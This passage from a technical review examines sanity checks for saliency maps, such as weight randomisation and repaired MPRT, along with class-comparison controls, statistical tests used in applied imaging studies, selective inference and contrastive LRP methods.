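The result was different for text. When BERT, a language model trained to classify sentences as positive or negative, was given random weights, its maps changed whether or not they included the multiplier. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the software adds up the scores over the list, so positive and negative products tend to cancel.

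Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend computing the map with and without the input multiplier to see how much of it comes from the input. This is good advice for images, but it doesn't help with guided backpropagation, which fails even though it uses no multiplier. If the similarity score is lower without the multiplier, that version isn't necessarily the better explanation, because part of the drop could come from noise.

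### Does the task decide the result?

Saliency maps from a trained network and a random one may look alike because both correctly highlight the same thing. An MNIST picture contains a digit on a black background, so there is little else to highlight. ImageNet photographs also often show one object near the centre. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that Adebayo and colleagues may have blamed the methods for a similarity that came from these tasks.

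The task is a statistical confounder. It determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures the researcher tests, so its effect on the saliency map can hide the effect of training. One proposed remedy is to compare trained and random networks on several tasks, including artificial ones in which the two should respond to different features.

In one such task, a network had to decide whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks, even on complete digits. Another task used MNIST pictures with a rectangle, a circle or nothing added. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

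They also placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, one from a group of five classes that included "espresso" and the other from a group of five that included "baboon". The correct label was always the class from the first group. After they trained a ResNet18 to about 77% accuracy, its guided backpropagation map highlighted the espresso and left out the baboon. The maps from a random network and from the ResNet18 before this extra training covered both pictures.

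These experiments show that guided backpropagation can react to training. The evidence is mainly example maps, without similarity scores over a large sample, but a few clear cases are enough to disprove the claim that the method never depends on the network. The experiments don't overturn the 2018 result on ordinary ImageNet classifiers, where a map that looks the same for a random network can't show what training changed. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the network, but they conclude that the test may be too easy to pass to tell good methods from bad ones.

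The experiments also don't test class sensitivity. "Baboon" wasn't one of the five classes in the espresso task, so the network could learn to ignore the baboon half of the picture for all five. A map for "banana" might have highlighted the espresso too. To find out, Yona and Greenfeld would have had to compute maps for two of the five classes on the same picture.

### What remains after randomisation

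Binder and colleagues started from a contradiction between two kinds of test. In the weight test, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. These methods did better than those three in an occlusion test, where the researchers replaced the highest-scoring parts of a photograph with blurred copies and recorded how fast the predicted class lost probability. They found this on three networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

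One reason is that the weight test rewards noise. Structural similarity includes the covariance between matching windows, which is about zero when the two maps are unrelated noise. If the noise is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the constant $C_2$ has its usual value of 0.0009, the second factor in the formula is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2} = \frac{0.0009}{0.0833+0.0833+0.0009} \approx 0.005$$

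A method that returned fresh noise every time would get a nearly perfect score. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient-based methods an advantage unrelated to the quality of their explanations.

The other reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the flat surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it either. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16, randomised the rest five times and computed LRP maps. The outline of a fish and the flagstick on a golf course stayed visible, while the lake and the grass stayed blank. An accurate map of the partly random network should show the same pattern.

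Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose the last trained layer has an activation of 5 on a dog's head and 1 on the grass, and the next layer multiplies each by a random weight from the same bell curve centred on zero. Ignoring signs, the grass makes the larger contribution only about 13% of the time. ResNets preserve even more, because their skip connections carry activations past a layer without using its weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were clearly correlated, so we should not expect such a network to produce a completely new map.

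These arguments explain why a map should change only partly when some layers are random. They are weaker at the last step of the cascade, when every layer is random, because no trained lower layers remain. In the X-ray example, the maps were almost the same even though all the weights were random.

The occlusion result doesn't show that guided backpropagation is sensitive to class either. If a photograph shows one object, covering its edges will lower the probability of the correct label, almost regardless of what that label is. A method that outlines the object for every class could therefore do well on this test.

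Binder and colleagues conclude that the weight test should only be used to check whether randomisation changes the map. They don't think it can be used to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, and the same limit applies to class comparisons.

### The repaired tests

Hedström and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, propose two fixes for the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) describes them at greater length. Smooth MPRT keeps the layer-by-layer procedure but averages the maps from many slightly altered copies of each input, which removes much of the noise that would otherwise make a method look sensitive to the randomisation.

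Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network at once and uses the entropy of the saliency map's scores to measure how much more complex the map becomes. It does not compare the maps from before and after randomisation pixel by pixel. Entropy is low when most scores are about the same and high when they are spread evenly over many values. If 90% of a map's scores are in one bin and 10% are in another, its entropy is about 0.47 bits. If randomising the network spreads them evenly over eight bins, the entropy rises to 3 bits.

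The entropy of an edge detector's map doesn't rise because the map doesn't change. A method that always returns noise shows no rise either, because its entropy is already high. Efficient MPRT therefore closes the loophole that Binder and colleagues found. It also doesn't depend on the order in which the layers are randomized.

Hedström and colleagues report that both versions are more reliable than the original. Each also changes what the test measures. Smooth MPRT evaluates averaged maps, which may behave differently from the single map a user would look at. The other version uses entropy, which depends on the distribution of score values and not on their positions, so a highlight could move from the dog to the cat without affecting the result.

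Even with a better test, a saliency method may pass on one network and fail on another. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the 2018 tests to networks that locate objects in a picture as well as naming them. The results depended more on the network than on the saliency method. Guided backpropagation behaved like an edge detector on one network, SSD, but its maps turned to noise on a randomised EfficientDet-D0. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has nothing to modify and computes the plain gradient. On a third network, Faster R-CNN, random weights produced a checkerboard pattern that raised the structural similarity. The study used only 15 images, and many of the changes were scored by eye, but the missing ReLUs explain the difference between SSD and EfficientDet-D0 well.

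No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have settled which version of the test to use. Work by Zheng and colleagues in 2025 supports the original concern about guided backpropagation and related rules, although they still see some value in the maps. Few people now dispute that an explanation should change when the model's weights change, but there is disagreement about how much it should change and what passing the test shows about a method.

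### Reacting to the weights and reacting to the class

A saliency map can depend on the model's weights but not on the target class. For example, an attention rollout map changes with the attention weights but is the same for every class.

A saliency map can also differ between classes without depending on the classifier. For example, a program could use a separate object detector to outline whatever the target class names. It would highlight the dog for "boxer" and the cat for "tiger cat", which is what people hope to see, but it would produce the same maps if the classifier being tested were completely random.

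The two properties overlap when only the final layer is random. That layer has one list of weights for each class, and replacing the "boxer" list with random numbers is like asking for the map of a class that nobody trained the network to recognise. A method that gives the same map for any list of final-layer weights fails both tests.

A method can pass the weight test at this step without being sensitive to class. In the earlier three-pixel example, the two logits' maps were almost identical because the logits shared a large part. Random final weights would usually remove that shared part and change the map a lot. The plain gradient would then pass, even though it hardly distinguishes the two classes in the trained network.

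Saliency maps can differ between classes even if the network has learned nothing. In an untrained network, the final-layer weights for "boxer" and "tiger cat" are two unrelated lists of random numbers. Reversing the sign of every "boxer" weight gives an equally likely network and reverses the sign of the correlation between the two gradient maps, so the average correlation over many random networks is zero.

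The trained networks that Li and colleagues tested had a clearly positive average, so on that measure alone, an untrained network would seem more class-sensitive than a trained one. (The comparison is rough, since the handling of signs and colour channels also affects the result.)

Nie and colleagues included random networks when they measured the distance between two classes' maps, but no study appears to have repeated the top-k agreement test, or the significance test based on it, on untrained networks.

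### Controls for a class comparison

To interpret a difference between two classes' saliency maps, a researcher can compare them with maps from a randomised network, and with an edge map and an intensity map, which need no network. The intensity map shows how far each pixel is from the reference value. The edge and intensity maps should have the same resolution as the saliency maps, because a sharp edge map will look unlike a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM map even if Grad-CAM favours areas with many edges.

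The five hypotheses below predict different patterns:

| If the map mainly shows | Two classes, trained network | Same two classes, randomised network | Similarity to edge map | Similarity to intensity map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned evidence for the class | Different, in a way that repeats after retraining | Any difference changes with each new set of random weights | Varies with the class | Varies with the class |
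| Arbitrary differences between logits | Different, but not in the same way after retraining | About as different as in the trained network | Low | Low |
| Edges | Nearly identical | Nearly identical, and like the trained maps | High for both classes | Usually lower |
| The input multiplier | Alike without signs | Alike without signs | Depends on the picture | High without signs, and lower if the multiplier is left out |
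| Everything the network responds to | Nearly identical | Nearly identical, but unlike the trained maps | Lower than for the randomised network | Depends on the picture |

The first two hypotheses both predict that the trained network's maps differ between classes, so a significant difference can't distinguish between them. The researcher needs to check whether the same difference appears in retrained networks. It won't repeat across networks with random weights, because each new set of weights is equally likely to give either class the higher saliency at any given location.

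The randomised network must use the same photographs and the same pairs of classes as the trained one. Using its own two most likely classes instead would be a mistake, as a simple case of Grad-CAM shows. Suppose the activations at every position in a random network's last layer have the same proportions and differ only in strength. The weighted sum of the activation maps then has the same sign everywhere, so each class gets either a blank map or the same map of total activation. The two most likely classes have the highest logits, so their maps are unlikely to be blank and would therefore be identical. With "boxer" and "tiger cat" as the targets, each map would have an even chance of being blank. Real activations are more varied, but the number of blank maps should still be reported beside the agreement score.

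Several sets of random weights are better than one, since a single set could by chance produce unusually similar or different maps. It also helps to randomise only the final layer as a separate control. This keeps the trained features and removes only what the network learned about combining them into classes.

Similarity to an edge map isn't a fault in itself. A network that recognises zebras by their stripes should have a map full of edges. What matters for a class comparison is whether the edges account for the similarity between the two classes' maps. Partial correlation can estimate this. If $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the two maps, and $r_{1e}$ and $r_{2e}$ are their correlations with the edge map, the correlation that remains after allowing for edges is

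$$r_{12\cdot e} = \frac{r_{12}-r_{1e}r_{2e}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1e}^2)(1-r_{2e}^2)}}$$

Suppose both maps have a correlation of 0.8 with the edge map. If their correlation with each other is 0.7, the partial correlation is only about 0.17, so edges explain most of the similarity. If their correlation with each other is 0.95, the partial correlation is about 0.86, and the maps must share something else, which might be image intensity or evidence that counts for both classes. The researcher can repeat the calculation with the intensity map, and then with the randomised network's map for each class.

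## What do tests on groups of images and on salient regions compare?

Biologists and neuroscientists often have two groups of images and want to know which parts of the body or brain distinguish them. One approach is to train a classifier, compute saliency maps and run a significance test on the maps. None of the applied studies below tests whether two classes' maps differ on the same image, so their p-values are not evidence about that difference.

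### Handwritten 0s and 1s

An edge detector can produce different maps for two groups of digits, as with the earlier dog and cat photographs. Suppose we run it on ten handwritten 0s and ten handwritten 1s, all centred in the frame. The 0s produce rings and the 1s produce pairs of vertical lines. A position on the left side of the ring might contain an edge in nine of the 0s but only one of the 1s. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, gives a p-value of about 0.001 for this difference.

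The test correctly rejects the null hypothesis that edges are equally common at this position in both kinds of picture, with no classifier involved.

When the maps do come from a classifier, the difference between the groups has two parts. Let $M_{ab}$ be the average saliency at this position over images of the digit $a$, with $b$ as the target class. Researchers usually compare "0" maps of 0s with "1" maps of 1s:

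$$M_{00}-M_{11} = (M_{00}-M_{01}) + (M_{01}-M_{11})$$

In the first bracket only the target class changes, and in the second only the images change. Class specificity concerns the first bracket, but the group comparison gives only the total. These made-up values show how misleading the total can be:

| Method | $M_{00}$ | $M_{01}$ | $M_{11}$ | Effect of target class | Effect of images | Group difference |
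| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge detector | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Class-specific method | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

The class-specific method shows no group difference because its two effects cancel. The same-image comparison separates these effects. It also gives $M_{10}$, so the researcher can measure the target class's effect on the 1s as well as the 0s.

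### Testing every pixel

If the images are aligned, as brain scans often are, the researcher can compare the groups at every position. Ordinary photographs are unsuitable for this comparison because the same pixel may show a dog's ear in one photograph and grass in another.

Testing every pixel of a 224 by 224 map takes 50,176 tests. Even if the groups didn't differ anywhere, about 2,500 of the tests would give a p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about one in a million here and leaves only the strongest differences significant. A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

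Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar scores, and a cluster-based permutation test makes use of this:

1. At each pixel, compute a t-statistic, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by its standard error.
2. Keep the pixels whose t-statistic exceeds a chosen cut-off, and join neighbouring ones into clusters.
3. Add up the t-statistics in each cluster.
4. Shuffle the group labels, repeat the first three steps and record the largest cluster sum. Do this many times.
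5. For each real cluster, find the share of all arrangements, including the original one, whose largest sum is at least as big. That share is the p-value.

For example, a row of eight pixels might have t-statistics of 0.4, 2.6, 3.1, 2.4, 0.9, −0.3, 2.2 and 0.1. With a cut-off of 2, there is a cluster of three pixels with a sum of 8.1 and a single pixel with 2.2. If 11 of 999 shuffles produce a sum of at least 8.1, the first cluster has a p-value of 12/1,000, or 0.012. If 430 produce a sum of at least 2.2, the p-value for the second is 0.431. (To find differences in both directions, the researcher also forms clusters of strongly negative values.)

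The test finds the largest cluster in the whole row after each shuffle, so the p-values account for the number of places where a cluster could have appeared. Each p-value applies to a whole cluster, so a significant result doesn't show that every pixel inside the cluster differs, or that the difference stops at its border.

The test is valid only if the shuffled items are exchangeable, which means that every arrangement would be equally likely if the null hypothesis were true. When comparing two groups of people, the researcher must keep each person's scans together during shuffling, because scans from the same person resemble one another. Treating them as scans from separate people would make the p-values too small. Exchangeability also requires the two groups' maps to have the same distribution under the null hypothesis, so equal averages don't guarantee a valid test.

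The same procedure can test class specificity if the researcher computes two maps per image and randomly swaps their target classes, which randomly reverses the sign of each image's difference map. An edge detector's difference map is zero everywhere, so it can't produce a false positive. The researcher should first put both maps on the same scale, or the test may detect only that one class has a brighter map of the same shape.

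The null hypothesis therefore depends on what the researcher shuffles:

| What the researcher shuffles | Null hypothesis | Does it concern class specificity? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group labels of different images | Both groups' maps have the same distribution | No, because the images differ too |
| The two target classes within each image | Swapping the target classes doesn't change the distribution of the maps | Yes |
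| Pixels within one map | High scores are scattered at random | No |
| Regions in one of two classifiers' rankings | The two rankings are unrelated | No |

### Women's and men's brains

The confound in the digit example can also arise with brain scans. In *A novel classification framework for genome-wide association study of whole brain MRI*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained small convolutional networks to predict genetic variants from single slices of brain scans. They chose their network design by testing it on the simpler task of telling men from women. The data were 13,722 slices from 1,009 people.

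To see what the network had used, Yu and colleagues computed Grad-CAM++ maps for the test images. They averaged the "male" maps over the men and the "female" maps over the women, then displayed the absolute difference between the two averages. They describe the bright areas as the ones that best discriminate between the classes.

This is the $M_{00}-M_{11}$ comparison from the digit example. The bright areas could show where the network uses different evidence for the two classes, or just where men's and women's scans look different. Fitting the scans to a template reduces differences in overall size but can leave differences in shape and brightness. Taking the absolute value also makes chance differences positive, so even comparing two random halves of the men would produce a map with some bright areas.

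Yu and colleagues tested the network's performance for significance, but not the saliency maps. They trained the network 20 times with the real labels and 20 times with shuffled ones, then compared the results, which gave very small p-values, such as 1.13 × 10⁻⁴⁸ for horizontal slices. This is good evidence that the slices contain information about sex, but it doesn't show where the information is.

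In *Deep learning for sex classification in resting-state and task functional brain networks*, Leming and Suckling (2021) computed maps for both sexes on every scan. They used functional MRI from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They converted each scan into a table of correlations between the activity of every pair of 116 brain regions, giving 6,670 connections. They then trained 300 classifiers on random subsets of the data, balanced so that the women and men had similar ages, head sizes and head movement. Together, the classifiers had an AUROC of 0.846, which is the probability of ranking a randomly chosen woman and man correctly.

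Leming and Suckling then averaged the Grad-CAM maps over both target classes, all 300 classifiers and three frequency bands, leaving one map per scan. Averaging over the classes removes the information needed to test class specificity. For example, a connection that scores 0.8 for "female" and 0 for "male" gets the same average as one that scores 0.4 for both.

They used the averaged maps to compare connections within three known brain systems with all other connections. With almost 100 million scores, even trivial differences would have been statistically significant, so they reported Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The largest effect, above 0.57, was for connections within the salience network, a group of brain regions whose name is unrelated to saliency maps. This suggests that these connections mattered more to the classifiers than most,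 but not that they pushed predictions towards one sex.

Leming and Suckling used an occlusion experiment to test more directly whether connections within the salience network helped. They trained 300 classifiers on random halves of the connections that always included those within the network, and another 300 on halves that excluded them. For scans of people at rest, the average AUROC was 0.8352 with those connections and 0.8308 without them. The difference was significant but very small, which is unsurprising because there were only 45 such connections. The null hypothesis was that classifiers do equally well with and without them, so the experiment tested whether the connections help to distinguish the sexes and didn't compare the evidence for "female" with the evidence for "male".

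The two methods gave different results for the central executive network, a system involved in demanding tasks. Its connections had unremarkable Grad-CAM scores, but removing all 1,105 connections that involved it significantly lowered the average AUROC, from 0.8364 to 0.8228 at rest and from 0.7059 to 0.6939 during a task. These included connections to other regions, so the test was broader than looking at the 45 connections inside the network. Even so, high saliency wasn't a reliable guide to which connections helped the classifiers.

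### Fish from six lakes

In *Identifying geographically differentiated features of Ethopian Nile tilapia (Oreochromis niloticus) morphology*, Wöber, Curto and colleagues (2021) studied how the fish's body shape varies between lakes. They photographed 209 fish from six Ethiopian lakes and trained VGG-16 to identify the lake from the photograph. It was correct 93.3% of the time, compared with 70.7% and 75.0% for two classifiers that used the positions of 14 hand-marked points on the body.

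Wöber and colleagues computed LRP and Grad-CAM maps and used a permutation test to decide which areas to count as important. The test randomly shuffles a map's scores across its pixels 10,000 times. At each pixel, it compares the average score in a 5-by-5-pixel window of the original map with the average in the same window of each shuffled map. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the shuffled average is at least as high as the original. They marked pixels with a p-value below 0.001 as important.

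The marked areas included parts of the fish, but also the background, bits of dirt and a pin that held some of the fish in place. The pin contributed to the prediction in the most confidently classified photograph from Lake Tana, and the background contributed in the corresponding photographs from Lakes Chamo and Langano.

A second analysis supported the suspicion that these artefacts had raised the accuracy. Wöber and colleagues used another model to summarise each photograph with 100 numbers and gave the 14 most relevant ones to two classifiers, which were 92.5% and 91.6% accurate. When they excluded numbers that varied with the background and used the 14 most relevant of the rest, accuracy fell to 72.1% and 74.4%. Some of the excluded numbers may have contained real information about the fish, so artefacts needn't account for the whole drop. Both classifiers still did well above the 19%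 expected from always guessing the most common lake.

The null hypothesis was that the high scores in one map are scattered at random, which is false for almost any map with a solid highlight. Suppose a map scores 1 in a solid square covering 5% of the picture and 0 elsewhere. A 25-pixel window inside the square has an average of 1. After the scores are shuffled, a window has that average only if all 25 of its pixels score 1, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³³. A blurred edge map would also give significant areas, as would a Grad-CAM map from an untrained network.

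The test therefore can't show that a marked area influenced the prediction. Wöber and colleagues used it as a repeatable way to outline the highlights, and they found the artefacts by looking inside the outlines. Marking pixels at a significance level of 0.001 without correcting for multiple tests would give about 50 false positives in a map of randomly scattered scores, though this matters little when the highlights are large.

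The test doesn't compare classes either. The pin is significant in a "Tana" map, but it might be equally bright in the "Ziway" map of the same photograph. Wöber and colleagues note that the pin had no influence on the prediction for a fish from Lake Ziway, but that fish is in a different photograph. Computing all six lakes' maps for each fish would show whether the pin counts towards Tana in particular.

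### A tactile illusion

In the Aristotle illusion, one small ball touched with two crossed fingers may feel like two. In the reverse illusion, two balls touch the outer sides of the crossed fingers and feel like one. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Neural decoding of Aristotle tactile illusion using deep learning-based fMRI classification*, scanned 30 people while they felt such stimuli, then trained classifiers on the scans. The best classifier distinguished the Aristotle illusion from the reverse illusion with 68.4% accuracy, and the reverse illusion from trials with the same stimulus but no illusion with 80.1% accuracy.

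They divided the Grad-CAM maps into 120 brain regions and calculated each participant's average saliency in each region. They then used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare each region's 30 values with the grand mean, the average over all regions and participants, and corrected for multiple tests by controlling the false discovery rate. In the first task, seven regions were significantly above the grand mean (p-values between 0.001 and 0.03), including the main touch area and several parietal regions. In the second task, the significant regions included the supplementary motor area and the middle cingulate cortex.

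The null hypothesis for each region was that its saliency typically equals the grand mean. Some regions will be above the mean in any uneven map, and they can be above it for every participant if the classifier tends to highlight the same positions in everyone. Suppose the grand mean is 0.4 and one region scores about 0.5 in all 30 people, whatever they felt. A two-sided signed-rank test then gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, although the map contains no information about the illusion.

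Lee and colleagues present the consistency across participants as evidence that the pattern is robust. The consistency makes it unlikely that a few unusual people produced the pattern, but it can't rule out a bias in the classifier, because maps from the same trained classifier share its biases.

The paper also doesn't report separate maps for the two outcomes of each task. Its formula for Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the network's output without specifying a class. The p-values identify regions with above-average saliency but don't show whether a region supports "one ball" or "two balls". To find out, a researcher could compute both maps for each trial, subtract one from the other and test the average difference in each region across the 30 participants. Running the original test on classifiers trained with shuffled labels would show how many regions it identifies when the labels are unrelated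 to the data.

### Comparing two classifiers

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method for finding shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are irrelevant to the task. OSCAR uses three classifiers. In one experiment, the classifier under test learned to recognise blond hair from 10,000 photographs of faces, in which 4,975 of the 5,000 blond people were women and 4,975 of the 5,000 others were men. A second classifier learned to predict gender, and a third, the baseline, learned to recognise blond hair from more balanced data.

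OSCAR divides each image into regions, ranks them by average saliency and takes each region's median rank over all test images. If the first classifier relies on gender, its ranking should resemble the gender classifier's. But the middle of the face may also rank highly in both for other reasons, so Achara and colleagues calculate a partial correlation that controls for the baseline classifier's ranking, just as the earlier calculation controlled for an edge map.

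With the network ResNet50 and Grad-CAM, the partial correlation for blond hair and gender was 0.96. It was 0.90 in a similar experiment with chest X-rays and 0.89 with brain scans, where the hidden attribute was sex. With more balanced training data, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces. This is good evidence that the measure responds to imbalance in the training data.

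OSCAR also distinguishes between whether a classifier's internal features contain information about gender and whether the classifier relies on it. A simple model could predict gender from the baseline's features almost as well as from the biased classifier's, with AUROCs of 0.972 and 0.982. The two classifiers differed much more in their accuracy for the worst-served group.

Achara and colleagues compute p-values by shuffling the regions 10,000 times. The null hypothesis for the simple correlation is that the two rankings are unrelated, and for the partial correlation that they have no relationship beyond what the baseline explains. Shuffling treats the regions as exchangeable, but neighbouring regions have similar saliency.

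The problem is greatest with small regions. Dividing a 224 by 224 pixel image into 8 by 8 pixel blocks gives 784 regions, but a Grad-CAM map from the last layer of ResNet50 has only 49 positions before enlargement. A correlation of 0.3 would have a p-value far below 0.0001 with 784 independent regions, but about 0.04 with 49. Correlations around 0.9 would be significant either way, so the problem affects weak correlations more than the main results. Achara and colleagues also resample the test images to get confidence intervals, which show how much the correlation depends on the choice of images.

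OSCAR compares classifiers that learned different tasks, and each map explains whichever label its classifier predicted, so it doesn't test whether the "blond" and "not blond" maps of one photograph differ. Comparing two target classes instead of two classifiers wouldn't fix this, because the null hypothesis would be that the maps are uncorrelated, not that they are the same. A significant positive correlation would mean that the two classes' maps are alike, but a non-significant one wouldn't prove that they differ.

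### Testing a region chosen from the same image

A different kind of test starts with one image and the region that its saliency map highlights. The researcher wants to know whether the region contains something unusual, such as a tumour, or only noise. This is difficult because the researcher uses the same pixels twice, first to select the region with the classifier and then to test it, which statisticians call double dipping.

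Suppose an image has 100 pixels of noise, each drawn from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If we pick one pixel in advance and test whether its true value is above zero, the chance of a p-value below 0.05 is 5%, as it should be. If we instead test the brightest pixel, the chance is $1-0.95^{100}$, or about 99%.

Selective inference corrects for the choice by comparing the result only with other results that would have led to the same choice. Say the brightest pixel is 2.6 and the second brightest is 2.4. We would have chosen the same pixel only if its value was above 2.4, so the corrected p-value is

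$$P(Z\ge 2.6 \mid Z>2.4)=\frac{P(Z\ge 2.6)}{P(Z>2.4)}=\frac{0.0047}{0.0082}\approx 0.57$$

The ordinary p-value of 0.0047 wrongly suggests a real signal. If the brightest pixel were 4.5 instead, the corrected p-value would be about 0.0004, so the method can still detect a strong signal.

In *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023) extended this idea to neural networks. They used CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, and defined the salient region as every pixel that scored above a threshold. One of their null hypotheses is that the region's average true brightness equals that of the same region in a reference image, such as a healthy person's brain scan. Another is that the two images have the same true brightness at every pixel in the region.

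For the test of averages, the calculation varies the difference between the two images while holding everything else about them fixed. It then finds all the values of the difference, $\mathcal{Z}$, for which the network would choose exactly the same region. The p-value is

$$p=P\big(|Z|\ge |z_{\text{obs}}| \;\big|\; Z\in\mathcal{Z}\big)$$

where $z_{\text{obs}}$ is the difference in the real images and $Z$ follows a bell curve centred on zero if the null hypothesis is true. Finding $\mathcal{Z}$ would be very hard for an arbitrary function. But convolution, ReLU and max-pooling are all piecewise linear, so each saliency score changes along straight segments as the difference changes. The software can follow the segments and find the exact points at which a pixel enters or leaves the region.

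In simulations with images of pure noise, the corrected test kept the false positive rate at the intended 5%, while the ordinary test did not. On a brain scan without a tumour, the network still highlighted a region, for which the ordinary p-value rounded to 0.00 and the corrected one was 0.43. On a scan with a tumour, both rounded to 0.00. These are individual examples, so the evidence that the corrected test controls the false positive rate comes from the simulations.

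A Bonferroni correction would also control false positives, but it would have to account for all $2^n$ possible regions in an image with $n$ pixels. Even for an 8 by 8 image, the significance threshold would be about 3 × 10⁻²¹. Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2025) explain in *si4onnx* that two other remedies also fall short, because splitting the data isn't feasible with a single image and shuffling the pixels can leave a few very bright pixels that the network highlights again.

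The si4onnx software calculates corrected p-values for many kinds of neural network. It offers a test against a reference image, like the one Miwa and colleagues used, and two tests that need only one image. In the simplest test, the null hypothesis is that the true pixel values have the same average inside and outside the salient region. The other single-image test compares the region with its immediate surroundings.

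All these tests assume that the image is a true signal plus normally distributed noise, and that the size and correlations of the noise are known or can be estimated from other data. These assumptions are a reasonable starting point for a brain scan but harder to justify for a photograph of a dog, where most of the variation between pixels comes from the scene.

These tests also compare pixel values. The classifier and the target class affect which region the researcher tests, but neither is part of the null hypothesis. If a network with random weights happens to highlight a tumour because it is bright, the corrected p-value may correctly be very small, although the network has learned nothing about tumours. Conversely, if a zebra's black and white stripes average to the same grey as the background, a test of inside against outside has no difference to detect, even if the network recognised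 the zebra by its stripes.

Running the test for two target classes doesn't solve the problem. If the "boxer" and "tiger cat" maps both highlight the dog's head, the same region is significant in both tests. Researchers can define their own regions with si4onnx, so they could select the pixels where the "boxer" score is higher than the "tiger cat" score. But the test would still compare the brightness of those pixels with that of other pixels.

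Double dipping can also bias a direct comparison of classes. Suppose a researcher computes both classes' maps for 800 photographs, finds the region where the average maps differ most, and tests the difference in that region on the same photographs. The p-value will be too small because the search tends to select places where chance enlarged the difference. Here the researcher can easily split the data, choosing the region with 400 of the photographs and testing it on the other 400. The cluster-based permutation test also avoids the problem, without splitting the data, because it repeats the search in every shuffle.

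## What happens when a method subtracts what the classes share?

A network predicts "boxer" over "tiger cat" when the "boxer" logit is larger, so a map of the difference between the two logits should show what separates the classes. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) asks "Why P, rather than Q?", where Q is the contrast class. Most contrastive methods start from an ordinary saliency method and remove what the target class shares with one or more contrast classes. The resulting maps differ more between classes, but part of that difference comes from the subtraction itself rather than from what the network has learned.

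### One difference, two maps

In the earlier three-pixel example, the "boxer" and "tiger cat" logits had gradients of (11, 10, 0) and (10, 11, 0), and their difference had a gradient of (1, −1, 0). Swapping the target and the contrast class only reverses the signs, so the positive parts of the two maps can never overlap, whatever the network has learned. The same is true of maps for the two probabilities of a two-class network.

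The subtraction also removes information about how much evidence counts for both classes, which some users need. The result would be (1, −1, 0) whether the shared part was absent or ten times as large as the difference.

### Contrastive relevance propagation

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, applied subtraction to layer-wise relevance propagation. They had found that LRP gave almost identical maps for a network's top three classes, and even for a random group of ten classes. Their method, contrastive LRP, has three steps:

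1. Compute the LRP map for the target class, say "zebra", starting from its logit.
2. Compute a second map for a virtual "not zebra" class, starting from the same total score. One version spreads the score equally over all the other classes. The other keeps the "zebra" output but reverses the signs of its final-layer weights.
3. Subtract the second map from the first and set negative values to zero.

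Since LRP preserves the total score, the two maps have the same sum and need no rescaling before the subtraction. The differences therefore add up to zero, so some pixels will score above zero unless the maps are identical. In the earlier four-layer example, the maps for the two classes were (41, 40) and (40, 41). Subtracting the second from the first and keeping the positive part leaves (1, 0), so a difference of about one part in 40 becomes the whole map.

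In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, ordinary LRP outlined both animals whichever class was the target, while contrastive LRP outlined only the target animal. Gu and colleagues report that, across many such photographs, the contrastive maps always differed between classes but didn't always make sense for every class. We would expect this, since the subtraction nearly always leaves something behind.

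They also concede that similar classes still get similar maps. The first version probably contributes to this because it spreads the score equally over all the other classes. On ImageNet, each of the other 999 classes gets about 0.1% of the score. When the target is "tiger shark", "great white shark" therefore has almost no influence on the contrast, so evidence that the two sharks share with few other classes stays in both maps.

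Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019) criticise the equal shares for another reason in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. In a small example network, the penalties from two other classes cancelled all the relevance of one hidden unit, and the map assigned relevance to the wrong input. Their version sets the starting scores with the softmax gradient, so the most likely of the other classes count most.

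### Weighting the contrast classes

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, apply the same idea to methods based on gradients. If $\phi^t$ is the ordinary map for the target class $t$, their weighted contrast is

$$\phi^t_{\text{weighted}} = \phi^t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\,\phi^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{P_s}{1-P_t}$$

The weights $\alpha_s$ add up to 1. They compare this with a mean contrast, which gives every other class the same weight, and a max contrast, which subtracts only the highest-scoring other class. For the earlier network with probabilities of about 0.72 for "boxer", 0.27 for "tiger cat" and 0.01 for "airliner", the weights in the "boxer" map are:

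| Contrast | "Tiger cat" | "Airliner" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Max | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The weighted contrast turns out to be a map of the probability. Taking the target class out of the sum in the earlier formula for the probability gradient gives

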